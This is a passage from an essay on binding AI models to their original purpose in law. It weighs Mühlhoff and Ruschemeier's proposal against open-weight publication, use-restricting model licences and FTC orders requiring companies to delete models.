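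Developers can also use a stated purpose to protect themselves. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems exclude high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to the AI Act. The exclusion doesn't change what the system can do, but it lets the provider say that it never intended the risky use.

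In the German paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say they think purpose limitation should also apply to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and that this rules out models with an open purpose. They propose that a democratic process, rather than the provider, determine a list of permitted purposes, users and contexts for these models. They leave the detailed list to a separate work.

A general-purpose model could exist under such a rule, but people could lawfully use it only for what the list allows. This is coherent, but the purpose fixed at training would then matter very little, because the list would apply whatever the developer had in mind. The rule would work as a licensing system for uses. The list would also have to cover an enormous range of harmless activities, from wedding speeches to chemistry homework, or describe them so generally that the insurer's app would fit too.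 A list of forbidden purposes would be much easier to write, but it would give up the proposal's idea that somebody should have to justify a use before it begins.

They also rely on the AI Act's category of systemic risk, which they had criticised in the English paper. They objected there that the category depends largely on the computing power used in training, although much smaller models can discriminate. The German paper's answer for general-purpose models applies only to those that pose a systemic risk. A university consortium's model would probably fall below that level, so the ordinary rule would apply.

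Under the ordinary rule, the consortium's model would have to stay in research because the consortium collected the images for research. The hospital could use the weights to study medical scans, but the chatbot company and the illustrator could not use them, even if the model had memorised no images. A company that scraped the same images for a commercial chatbot could put its model into products, because that was its purpose from the start. The rule would therefore restrict the universities more than the company, unless a public body refused to accept the company's purpose. The proposal needs that public body to work against large developers.

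### Open weights, borders and research

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not want to ban open models. They think a binding purpose would make publication more acceptable. The developer of a registered model would have to wait for the authority's permission before publishing it. The authority could instead order "hosted access", where the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets approved users send it requests. A hospital that did this could turn the insurer away, and independent researchers could still test the model for risks.

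A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Anyone who holds a copy would still be legally bound by the purpose, but the authority may be unable to identify them. A model's origin can also be hard to trace. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often train models on the output of other models and rarely disclose this in a standard way. An insurer could have the depression model label its hotline recordings, train a new model on the labels and delete the original model. That would still be a forbidden use, but the new model would contain none of the old weights.

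The German paper acknowledges that global technologies are hard to regulate through national enforcement. An EU law could penalize an insurer that uses the model on Europeans, but it would not protect an applicant in Canada whose insurer had downloaded the same file. Data protection law is useful despite the same limit, and the rule would be too, but the limit strengthens the case for hosted access.

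The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objected to purpose limitation in 2013, writing that the value of big data lies in patterns that nobody predicted, so it makes little sense to demand a purpose in advance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that their rule restricts the finished model but not the exploration. Basic research would count as a valid purpose, but using the resulting model in practice would require a new review.

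This is a good answer for scientists who work with new data. If the depression model unexpectedly detected early Parkinson's disease, clinics would need medical device approval anyway, so another review might add little. The burden is greater for old anonymised datasets. Once the names were removed, nobody had to record what the data were for, and a university that could not prove the original purpose could not train on them.

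### Licences that restrict use

Developers have tried for years to attach purposes to models by private means. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a short document for each model, with sections on intended and out-of-scope uses. One of its out-of-scope examples warns against using a model on very short texts. Such a warning helps careful users, but no one is obliged to follow it.

Data licences can carry a purpose from the data to the model by contract, much as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to do. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) introduced the Montreal Data License, which can grant a right to use data only for research. The holder may use the trained model for research but may not give it to others. A separate right to publish allows sharing, but the model may still be used only for research and publication. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith,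 Deng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar norm for practitioners, that nobody should use derivatives of research data outside research.

Many models come with licences that forbid particular uses, such as spreading disinformation. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and about 12% of those licences restricted what the model could be used for. They also ran an online tool for writing such licences, with which people created more than 300 in 14 months. Users most often chose the version that allows only research, so there is demand for binding a model to a purpose.

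There is much less evidence that these licences change what people do. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking". Software can find a licensed component in published code, but it cannot show that an employer uses a model to reject applicants. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) addresses a related problem by recoding data so that only one authorised model can process them. A similar restriction on a model would not distinguish a doctor's use from an insurer's, because both want the same computation.

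The legal basis is weak as well. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 referred to an acceptable use policy. Even when a model does refer to one, users may never have agreed to it, and American courts are often sceptical of terms that people can reach only through a link. A policy can also contradict the licence. Alibaba publishes usage rules for its Qwen models but releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights for any purpose. Such licences depend on copyright, and it is doubtful that copyright protects weights, since no human wrote them.

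Open-source advocates object to these restrictions in principle because they want everyone to be free to run software for any purpose. Supporters can reply that developers would publish less without them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that the licences express ethical commitments but are not enough on their own to govern downstream harm. A statute would fix the licences' legal defects, since it would bind people who had never accepted a licence and would not depend on copyright, but it would not make violations easier to detect.

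### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a different approach. It sometimes orders companies that obtained or used data unlawfully to destroy the models they built with that data. Its 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data, which the company had obtained through a personality quiz. But Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy, so the case is poor evidence of how deletion works in practice.

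In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures while misleading customers about how it used the technology. Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already launched a newer model that did not use those pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

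In a 2023 FTC settlement over facial recognition in its shops, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Of these four cases, this is the closest the FTC came to reaching models held by third parties. It was possible because Rite Aid knew whom it had dealt with, whereas a developer that has put weights online does not know who has them.

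These orders remove a company's reward for breaking the law, which a fine may not do if the model is valuable enough. But they punish unlawful conduct, and the hospital in the depression example did nothing unlawful, because its patients consented and it anonymised their data. So a regulator following the FTC's approach would have no grounds to act when the hospital sold the model. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule, the sale would be a breach.

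The orders also concerned fairly narrow systems. Destroying a general-purpose model because a small part of its training data was unlawful could waste hundreds of millions of dollars and harm innocent users. EU data protection regulators have to weigh such consequences before ordering erasure. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books left its models intact. But if regulators never order the deletion of large models, developers may reasonably conclude that a big enough model is safe from deletion. A regulator could instead require the developer to leave the data out of the next model. This would cost much less, because developers replace their models often, but people would keep using the old one until then.

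A law on purpose limitation for models would need some sanction of this kind. Ordering deletion would work in the insurer's case, because the insurer is easy to identify and keeps its single-purpose model on its own servers. It would not work in the consortium's case once thousands of people had downloaded the weights, because the order would stop the universities from using their own model and leave every other copy in use.
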